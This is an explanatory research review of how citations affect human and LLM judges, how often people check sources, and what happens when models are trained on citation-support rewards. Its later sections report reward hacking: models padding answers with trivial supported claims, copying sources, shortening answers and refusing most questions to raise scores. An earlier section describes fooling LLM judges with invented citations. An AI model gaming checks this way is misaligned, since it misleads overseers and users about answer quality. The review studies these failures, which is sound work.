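Expertise is the obvious explanation, since someone who works on a subject often knows what a paper found and can see when it doesn't support the sentence that cites it. The experiment by Li and Aral is consistent with this, because links impressed people with a college degree less than people without one. But a degree is a poor measure of how well someone knows the subject. The SciArena researchers also had an hour of training, which may have made them pay more attention to citations than they would at work.

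Voters on both platforms could look up the sources, so access alone can't explain much. Researchers may have been more willing to check them, or may not have needed to. SciArena answers cite papers by author and year, and a specialist can recognize "Wei et al. 2023" without a click, while a member of the public who sees a link to an unfamiliar blog has to open it.

The type of question seems a weaker explanation. On Search Arena, the number of citations mattered most for questions that asked for analysis and had no significant effect on requests for practical guidance, such as how to fix a program. Users may go by the citations in an analysis because they can't easily test it the way they can try out a fix. Most SciArena questions ask for an explanation of a concept, the state of research or its open problems, which is much closer to analysis than to practical guidance. If the type of question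 explained the difference, the number of citations should have had a large effect on SciArena, but it had almost none.

The platforms' design probably contributes too. SciArena gives both models the same 30 passages from the literature, so an answer with more citations doesn't come from a wider search. On Search Arena, each system runs its own search, so some of the public's apparent bias toward citations may be a reasonable preference for systems that found more.

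Expertise and the shared passages together seem the most likely explanation, but the existing votes aren't enough to separate their effects. Separating them would require researchers and members of the public to vote on the same answers, with every good link in some of those answers replaced by a bad one.

### LLM judges that see only the citations

Many of these votes now come from language models, which developers use as judges to rank systems and produce training data. The judge usually gets a question and two answers but not the cited pages. Unlike a citation checker that reads the source, it can assess the references only by how they look and what it learned about them in training.

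These AI judges agree only moderately with researchers. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 judge setups on 2,000 pairs of SciArena answers. The best, OpenAI's o3, chose the same answer as the researcher in 65.1% of cases, and the worst did so in 57.5%. Guessing would give 50%. When a second researcher from a related field judged a sample of the answers, the two researchers agreed 82% of the time.

Hou and colleagues compared the tastes of four open judges with those of researchers. Their prompt told the judges to consider "appropriate use of citations", so some attention to references was part of the task. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for a lead of one standard deviation:

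| | Variety, SciArena | Number, SciArena | Variety, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | +11.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | +7.5 | −2.1 | +7.8 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | +5.2 | Not significant | +8.8 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | +6.2 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Skywork-Critic (70B) | +7.0 | −12.8 | Not significant |

On SciArena, variety increased the judges' preference for an answer about three to four times as much as it did researchers'. On the much smaller ResearchQA, it had less effect on the judges than on people, so citations don't always influence models more than people. The judges also differed. Skywork, the only one of the four that its developers trained specifically to compare answers, strongly favored answers with fewer citations, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference.

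More worryingly, none of the judges penalized mismatches between the text and the reference list the way researchers did. A judge can notice these mismatches without the sources, for example when the text cites a seventh reference but the list has only six.

Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text alone. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points, so the references do affect their choices. But the penalty wasn't proportional to the severity of the damage. Every judge penalized a wrong year in the past more than a year in the future, although a paper can't have been published in the future.

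Swapping the web addresses among the references had the smallest effect, 2 to 4 points, and it was significant for only two of the judges. For a reader, this may be the worst of the four changes, because the links lead to the wrong papers. A judge that can't open the links is unlikely to notice, because the list still looks normal. Scrambled titles look bad but do less harm, since the links still work.

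### Invented references on wrong answers

A judge's bias toward references is dangerous when it outweighs the content of an answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A language model added invented citations, names of institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer in each pair, for example by crediting the claim to a 2025 study by a Dr. Smith at MIT. The correct answer had none of these additions. Three judges then picked the better answer in each pair.

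With a standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Google's Gemma 4 (26B) 51.0%, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

The judges may have made some of these errors because they believed the misconception themselves, not because of the references. Another test in the same study also used TruthfulQA questions, but its wrong answers merely sounded confident and its correct ones hesitant. The same three judges were right 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of the time, so the false references and jargon, rather than the difficulty of the questions, probably caused most of the errors. Since the references and jargon always appeared together, it is unclear how many errors the references would have caused alone.

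Yin and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Warning:** the prompt tells the judge in advance to beware of this bias.
- **Self-critique:** the judge chooses, examines its own choice for signs of the bias, and then decides again.
- **Trained critic:** a separate model, which its developers had trained to detect four other biases, comments on the choice before the judge decides again.

This is how often the judges then picked the correct answer:

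| Judge | Standard prompt | Trained critic | Self-critique | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 77.6% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 51.0% | 61.8% | 65.6% | 74.8% |

The warning worked best for all three judges. With the warning, Claude corrected 62 of the 106 pairs it had got wrong and made about three new errors. With self-critique, it corrected only 28. In the other cases, it typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called its original choice unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. When the self-critique instructions covered bias in general and didn't mention false authority, Claude's score rose only to 80.8%.

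This test may overstate the gains because the answer with references is always the wrong one, so a judge could get a perfect score by rejecting every answer that cites anything. A judge that applies the warning too broadly would score well here but wrongly mark down answers with real citations elsewhere. To rule that out, the test would need pairs in which the correct answer has real references and the wrong one has invented references or none.

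A warning also doesn't show judges which references are genuine. Hou and colleagues suggest giving judges access to the cited documents, which would let them check the content of a source instead of how scholarly it looks.

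## Do citations help people catch wrong answers?

Citations help people catch wrong answers, but links alone help only a little because few people open them. In one experiment, links raised the share of wrong answers that participants rejected from about 20% to 27%. In another, which counted only people who had looked at the evidence, participants rejected about 74% of wrong answers when they had the full source, 81% when they had three passages from it, and 41% when they had an AI's explanation instead.

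### Answers with and without links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta answered each question. Participants didn't know that half of its answers were wrong.

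Theta was fictional, and the researchers had prepared its answers with ChatGPT and found the links with Perplexity. Some answers were a single sentence, and others added a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web.

| Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Time, right answers | Time, wrong answers |
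|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 67.2% | 21.8% | 63 s | 53 s |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 65 s | 63 s |
| With links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 74 s | 83 s |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 78 s | 86 s |

The explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as they should if citations work as a check. Search-backed answers usually have both an explanation and links, so comparing the second row with the last is most realistic. In that comparison, participants who had links rejected about six percentage points more of the wrong answers, but still accepted 77% of them.

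That figure is so high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, and wrong answers to such questions tend to sound more plausible than right ones. The differences between the rows are more informative than the absolute figures.

Participants opened at least one link in 26% of the cases that included links. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one and 45 did so every time. Participants were no more likely to open a link when Theta was wrong (25%) than when it was right (27%).

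When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link rejected its answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. People who opened a link also took about twice as long. Surprisingly, 63% of them still ended up with the wrong answer, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

Links also raised participants' confidence when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong one-sentence answer, participants rated their confidence in their own final answer at 4.9 out of 7 without links and 5.4 with them, and most of those final answers were wrong.

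Participants could have spotted some errors without clicking on a source, because three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants rejected 30% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 17% of the other wrong answers. Only three explanations were inconsistent, so the questions themselves could account for part of the difference.

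### Passages and explanations

An earlier experiment put the evidence directly in front of people. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers judge 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims were hard, because other people had written them to fool readers. Each group of 16 saw different material, and ChatGPT's verdict on the claims was right 78% of the time. This is how often people judged correctly:

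| Shown with the claim | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, plus verdict and explanation citing them | 87% | 43% |

People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.0 minute with the explanation. When ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse with its explanation than with no help.

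The last row is the closest to a search-backed answer shown beside its sources. People in that group took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read the passages. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, they scored 11 points lower than people who had only the passages. That difference isn't significant with 16 people per group, but we see no sign that adding a cited explanation to the passages helped people catch errors.

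These differences don't show up in overall accuracy, which was 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. People were 8 points more accurate with explanations than with passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy would therefore be equal if the AI were right about 70% of the time (19/27), and ChatGPT in 2023 was right not much more often than that. With a more accurate model, explanations should give higher overall accuracy than passages, but people would still be worse at catching the remaining errors.

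### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI's explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer with less effort than working out the answer from scratch.

Fok and Weld's main example is an AI that says a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A person who gets only this answer has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, which seem to take very long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check.

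Small changes to the maze task can remove the benefit. A drawing of 90% of the path probably still helps. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, and the AI draws the path to only one, the person still has to find the other two paths, so the drawing saves little work. Fok and Weld didn't test these conjectures.

Fok and Weld list 29 experiments in which an AI advised people and explained its advice. In five, the explanations let the person and the AI together do better than either could alone, and they judged that only in those five did the explanation allow people to verify the answer. In most of the others, the explanation showed which features had influenced the AI, such as which words in a review. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the results, which weakens the evidence that being able to verify the answer made the difference.

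Some citations make a claim much easier to check than others. Suppose an AI search answer says that Brinmouth's ferry terminal served 48,000 passengers in June 2025. If the harbour authority's sentence about this appears next to the claim, the reader can check it in seconds. A link to the authority's 90-page annual report is much less useful, because finding the number could take as long as a new search. If the answer says that Brinmouth has the country's busiest ferry terminal, the terminal's own passenger figures aren't enough to check the claim. The reader also needs the figures for the other terminals, or a page that ranks them.

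Fok and Weld give an example of a quotation that works if the source is trusted. The question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the sentence that names Ulm is highlighted in a biography. In a contrasting example, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review as a whole pans the film. A citation can mislead in the same way if it quotes the one sentence on a page that agrees with the answer.

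A cited page can also be enough to confirm a claim but not to disprove it. If the page doesn't support the claim, the claim may still be true, just as a maze may have a solution even if the path someone drew crosses a wall. A reader who finds no support on the page still has to research the question, so the citation has saved no time.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers made of direct quotations with answers that reworded and combined their sources more and more freely. People rated the freer answers as up to 200% more useful, but they took up to three times as long to verify the cited information, and the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half. Reworded sentences take more work to check because readers have to make sure that the meaning hasn't changed, whereas a quotation only has to be checked for missing context.

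### How often people open the sources

Ordinary users hardly ever click on the sources of an AI answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, draws on browsing data that 900 American adults agreed to share. It found, as quoted in the blog post *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, that people clicked on a link inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

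According to PPC Land's *google disputes pew study showing ai overviews reduce clicks by half*, Google said the study of 68,879 searches had a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset." An unusual mix of searches could well distort the comparison between the 8% and 15% click rates, but it would have to be very unusual to turn a high click rate on cited sources into 1%.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also concludes that people very rarely click on the cited sources. It gives the same 8% and 15% figures, apparently from the same panel, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds that the data can't show whether the summaries cause the drop in clicks.

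People report checking AI answers more than this suggests. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many said they check AI output, for example against other online resources. People tend to make themselves look good in surveys, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Someone who doubts an AI Overview may run another search instead of clicking the link, and many searches are too trivial to check.

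People check citations only a little more often when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning references in the instructions. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. The sample is too small for a precise figure, but the students mostly judged the answers without looking at the evidence, even though judging them was their only task.

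### The chance of a catch

For a citation to expose a wrong answer, three things have to happen. The error has to show up as missing support, the grader has to open the source, and the grader has to notice the problem. The chance of a catch is the product:

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{support missing}) \times P(\text{source opened}) \times P(\text{problem noticed})$$

Each probability applies to wrong answers for which the previous steps have happened. The first is below 1 because the cited page sometimes supports the wrong answer.

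Suppose that 60% of wrong answers lack support and that a grader who opens the source notices this 75% of the time. The 60% is an assumption. So is the 75%, although it is close to what people achieved in the experiment with full source texts described below. For the second factor, take 10%, roughly the share of cited answers that participants checked in Ding and colleagues' trust experiment. Then:

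$$0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.045$$

Of 1,000 wrong answers, 600 would lack support from their cited sources. Graders would open the source for 60 of those and notice the problem in 45. If they opened sources at the 1% click rate from Pew's data, they would catch four or five.

If the grader must open every source, the catch rate rises tenfold to 45%. Of the 1,000 errors, 550 still get through. In 400 of those, the cited source supports the error, so reading it more carefully would not help. The grader simply overlooks the other 150.

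The example's assumed values may be too high for web links. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who didn't open a link still rejected 24.2% of wrong answers, through knowledge, luck or suspicion. Those who opened one rejected 37.0%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, opening a link exposed only about 17% of the errors that people would have missed without it (12.8 of the remaining 75.8 percentage points). This is an estimate of the first and third factors combined, for which the example assumes 45%.

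| Source opened | Catch rate, assumed values (45%) | Catch rate, estimate from Kim and colleagues (17%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% of the time | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Every time | 45% | 17% |

Graders who open every cited source will also find right answers that their citations don't support. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and 30% of the 900 right ones lack support (again an assumption). With the same 75% chance of noticing, graders would flag 45 wrong answers and about 200 right ones. Fewer than one in five flagged answers would be wrong, and finding those would take the research that the citations were supposed to save.

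### Links, passages, highlights and verdicts

The calculation suggests that people would catch more errors if they could see the evidence without clicking, or if problems in it were easier to notice. Researchers have tested several designs meant to achieve one or both.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared a full document with shorter forms of help. Its 162 participants judged an AI's answers to questions such as where a study took place and what it found. The AI had extracted the answers from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong, for example "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland. One group got the whole article as a PDF, as a reader would after clicking a link. Another got the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. A third got an explanation written by a second AI.

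The text of the paper gives overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. Together with the 30% of wrong answers, these are enough to work out the two rates that matter. If *w* is the share of wrong answers that people accept, then:

$$\text{accepted} - \text{accuracy} = 0.3\,(2w - 1)$$

For the group with AI explanations, 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so *w* is about 0.59 and people caught about 41% of the errors. The last two columns come from this calculation:

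| Evidence | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 s | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 s | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 s | 80.8% | 98% | 41% |

Showing people passages cut the time they took by more than a quarter but made them slightly too suspicious, perhaps because the three paragraphs sometimes lacked the evidence. People who saw the explanation were the fastest but caught the fewest wrong answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed this problem. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, people made clearly better judgments with the full text than with the explanation.

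The 41% isn't a fair estimate for a good citation checker. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer, but that AI was prompted to *justify* the answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes objected anyway. The result therefore shows what happens when a checker usually endorses wrong answers. People were misled even though they trusted the explanation no more than other participants trusted the PDF or the passages. They did trust the AI that had written the answers more than the other participants did.

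In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested real verdicts from an assistant they built. The assistant splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. For each version of the test, they showed about 70 paid raters a different selection of its output and had them judge sentences from Gemini's answers. The analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure, and its verdict was right on only 60.5% of them.

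Raters without help were correct 71.3% of the time when the assistant was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. With search results and quotations but no verdict, raters reached 79.3% and 64.0%. Only this version raised accuracy when the assistant was right without lowering it when the assistant was wrong. With quotations, reasoning and a verdict, raters were correct 86% of the time when the assistant was right, but they did significantly worse than raters without help when it was wrong.

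A verdict with a confidence score did significant harm, but a verdict alone did not. Two full arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt, possibly because raters ignored them. These results came despite repeated warnings in the interface that the assistant's output could be misleading.

Evidence can also appear next to the claim. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), 60 people looked for errors in summaries of data. In some of the summaries, they could hover over a number to see where it came from, which cut the time they took to decide by 20%. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes citations that open a small window with the steps and results behind a claim about data. With these citations, people rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did without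 an explanation. Both changes are in the right direction, though rating a claim's accuracy is different from deciding whether to accept or reject it.

Highlights can help or hurt depending on what they mark. In *HoT* (2025), a model marks the key facts in a question and the places in its answer that use them. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to math and reading problems were right, with at most two minutes for each:

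| | Average time | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 62 s | 79% | 72% |
| With highlights | 47 s | 84% | 55% |

The same model wrote the answers and chose the highlights, so wrong answers looked as well supported as right ones. The paper argues that highlights still help in practice because models are usually right. On these figures, that holds if more than about 75% of the answers are right and overall accuracy is the only goal.

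*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) found that people choosing products with an AI search tool relied on it too much when it was wrong. They spotted substantially more of its errors when colors marked information that might be wrong.

Such warnings don't always work. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking the model's uncertainty word by word made people agree with it more. Marking uncertainty in the relations stated in an answer led people to click on fewer links and run fewer web searches. People seem to have treated these marks as a substitute for checking.

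Showing people detailed evidence may not change how much they rely on an AI's text. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an answer about research papers with its evidence. In a small study where people wrote with an AI's help, the interface lowered their trust in the model, but they relied on its text about as much as before. They may have been too busy with the writing and an unfamiliar interface to act on their doubts.

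### Paid graders and ordinary users

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to judge whether something was right, which changes the second factor in particular. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant had not opened the evidence, and Si and colleagues printed the passages on the page. Both studies measured how well people judge evidence they have seen, so we can't use their results to estimate how many errors someone would catch while planning a trip or looking up a symptom.

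Graders also have more time than users. In the test of the ten versions, Jain and colleagues' raters completed about 14 sentences per paid hour, or about four minutes per sentence. An employer can also require graders to open each source, show them quotations, and withhold the verdict. These measures aren't possible with a user who reads the answer and leaves.

Expertise offers only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowdworkers on decisions about tutoring and found that when the AI suggested a wrong label, tutors followed it 66% of the time and crowdworkers 76%. A written rationale made people rely on wrong suggestions more, while highlighted text made no significant difference. The study didn't involve citations, but the pattern resembles the results for explanations in fact-checking.

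The best form of help can also change as raters improve. Between the first and last rounds of Jain and colleagues' study, raters working without help improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences. By the last round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence score made raters less accurate.

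Before the raters had that much practice, dividing the work between them and the AI gave the best results. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the full set. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the AI judged only the sentences where its confidence was high and a majority vote of raters decided the other 280, and to 91.3% when those raters also saw the quotations.

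## What happens when models are trained to pass citation checks?

Models trained on citation scores learn to write better-supported answers, but those answers aren't necessarily more accurate or useful. In a 2026 experiment, a model rewarded only for supported sentences raised its support score from 87% to 99%. It did so largely by copying its sources and cutting its answers from 74 words to 14, and it gave fewer correct answers than before. Rewards that also cover an answer's content seem to avoid the worst of these problems.

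### WebGPT and GopherCite

OpenAI's WebGPT is an early example of a model trained to cite. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model had to collect quotations while browsing and cite them in its answer. These references were mainly for the human graders, who would otherwise have had to research every answer themselves. Nakano and colleagues also expected graders to agree more often on whether sources support a claim than on whether the claim is true.

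Graders compared two answers at a time and were told to look for relevance, coherence and trustworthy references. A second model, the reward model, learned from about 16,000 of these comparisons to predict which answer graders would choose. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest predicted score. Graders preferred its answers 56% of the time over answers that people wrote using the same browser. Other graders, who saw no citations, preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time over the top-voted Reddit answers, so the look of the references can't explain that result. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative.

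Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that graders find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's habit of accepting the assumptions in a question. For example, WebGPT was asked whether you will succeed at something if you dream of it and make a wish, and it replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

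DeepMind's GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), graders judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. When GopherCite gave no answer to the 30% of questions with the lowest reward-model scores, the rates for the rest rose to about 90% and 80%.

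On TruthfulQA, 59% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22% were true and informative, compared with 21% for the original model, which cited nothing. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues attribute this partly to the task. If no page says that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, the model can't find a quote to support the true answer.

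They also warned about cherry-picked quotations, such as one from a study that several later studies failed to replicate. Their reward model couldn't have detected this because it was given only the quotation, not the rest of the page. Graders also saw only the quotation.

### From a citation score to a reward

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so newer projects let a citation checker or an LLM judge supply the score. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization):

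1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker gives each answer a score *R*, such as the share of its sentences that the sources support.
3. The software compares each score with the group's average *μ* and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation *σ*.
4. Training makes the text of above-average answers more likely and the text of below-average answers less likely.

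The result of the third step is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the whole first answer more likely, including any unsupported sentence in it.

Training reinforces any behavior the model happens to try that raises the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not. Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from its original behavior. This limits how far the model can change, but it penalizes good changes as well as bad ones.

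### The reward in DeepRubric

DeepRubric, which Zhu and colleagues published in June 2026, combines a citation score with several other rewards. To make the training data, a language model splits a topic into ever narrower questions and finds documents for each. It then turns the result into one research task and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading the report. There are 9,064 such tasks, with an average of seven criteria each. The agent, built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, writes eight reports per task, and each gets this reward:

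$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

The format reward is for using the expected structure, and the search reward is for making up to six tool calls. For the citation reward, an LLM judge rates every claim for recall and precision, and the software takes the harmonic mean:

| Claim | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
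| Cited, with full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, with partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, without support | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, but needs a source | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, and needs no source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The recall prompt counts support for most of a statement as full support. The precision prompt is even more lenient and accepts a snippet that supports only some of the statement's key points.

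Under the last row of the table, a model can also easily raise its score by adding sentences that need no source, such as transitions and summaries. If 20 cited claims score an average of 0.7, adding ten of these sentences raises the average to 0.8.

These claim scores make up only 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% depends on whether the cited sources appear in the search results, whether the cited passages are long enough, and how numerous and evenly spread the citations are. A report with six well-spaced citations to irrelevant sources could therefore earn 0.4 out of 1. These loopholes follow from the formulas and prompts, but the agent may not have learned to use them.

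Support for claims accounts for 12% of the total reward (0.2 × 0.6). In a report with 20 claims, one unsupported claim lowers the reward by at most 0.006. Meeting one more of seven equally weighted criteria raises it by 0.071, about 12 times as much. Since GRPO compares reports on the same task, the small penalty can still matter if the reports are otherwise equally good.

The rubric partly makes up for the lenient citation score. For criteria about facts, the judge receives documents that contain the right information, so it can penalize a false statement even if the agent found a page to support it. But each task has only about four such criteria, and a false claim that none of them covers can go unnoticed.

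### Better support, similar accuracy

The closest relative of DeepRubric is DR Tulu, a research agent built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, also combined a citation reward with a rubric, but a language model kept adding criteria during training. Both teams first trained their agents on examples written by a stronger model and then used reinforcement learning. This is how the second stage changed their scores on a test with questions about scientific literature:

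| | DeepRubric, before | DeepRubric, after | DR Tulu, before | DR Tulu, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 83.9 | 91.5 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Citation recall | 61.4 | 72.2 | 51.6 | 71.6 |
| Content required by the test's rubric | 78.4 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Relevance of the answer | 94.2 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 98.8 |

Support improved without an obvious loss elsewhere, but none of these figures measures the share of claims that are true. DR Tulu was also tested on questions with short, known answers. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy on SimpleQA had barely changed, from 75.5% to 75.9%. It rose from 66.5% to 68.9% on questions that combine two Wikipedia articles and from 31.9% to 39.0% on a test of finding information within websites. Reinforcement learning had used only long-form questions, so some gain on short ones is a good sign, but the gains are much smaller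 than the 20 to 25 points in citation quality.

The citation reward may have contributed little after the early stages of training. Shao and colleagues split a training run at step 650 and continued it with and without that reward. At step 1,300, the average score over four tests was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. On the literature test, which includes citation quality, the scores were 86.4 with it and 86.7 without it. Both versions had received the reward for the first 650 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that training would have worked as well without it from the start.

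Other rewards don't depend in the same way on a judge of whether a source supports a claim. *SelfCite* (2025) uses self-supervision, so its training signal doesn't come from human labels. *ATTRICITE* (2026) hides a citation in a published paper and has a model search for the missing source. The reward is 1 if the model picks the paper that the author cited and 0 otherwise. A model can't earn the reward with just any source that agrees with the claim, but it also gets nothing for finding a better paper than the author did.

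### A higher score without a better answer

Suppose someone asks whether the ferry from Brinmouth runs in winter, and the answer makes ten claims. Citations support seven of them, including the terminal's cost and opening date, but not the claim that the ferry runs all winter. Citation recall, counted by claim, is 70%.

The model now adds ten trivial claims that the sources also support, for example that Brinmouth is a port and that the terminal has a car park. Seventeen of the 20 claims have support, so recall rises to 85%, but the reader still can't rely on the one claim that matters. If these were the only two answers in a GRPO group, the padded answer would get an advantage of +1 and the original −1. Deleting the three unsupported claims would raise recall to 100%, but the answer would no longer say whether the ferry runs in winter.

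Models do pad their answers in training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were factually correct, a score with the same weakness as citation recall. The trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for detail raised the factual scores further but lowered the win rate to 36.9%, because the model added general, true statements that were less relevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found supported but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of long answers, and one method's reward rose with the number of such claims.

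Copying works even better. A copied sentence nearly always has support, as in the test by Gao and colleagues where pasting in the top search result scored 99.4%. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, express the score as

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

where *s*<sub>c</sub> and *s*<sub>a</sub> are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that have support, and *ρ* is the share of sentences that are copied. In one dataset, people had found 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of self-written ones unsupported. At those rates, copying 70% of the sentences instead of 40% would raise the score from 92% to 95%, even if the model's own sentences were no more reliable than before.

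Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B with the share of supported sentences as its reward. They also tried two common defenses, a KL penalty and a penalty for copying:

| Training | Support score | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
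| With KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The last column is the share of known short answers that appear in the model's text. All three versions scored higher on support than the original model but included fewer of the known answers. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the copying penalty, the model refused to answer most questions.

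A model can also drop difficult claims without refusing to answer. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. Citation recall and citation precision don't measure what an answer leaves out.

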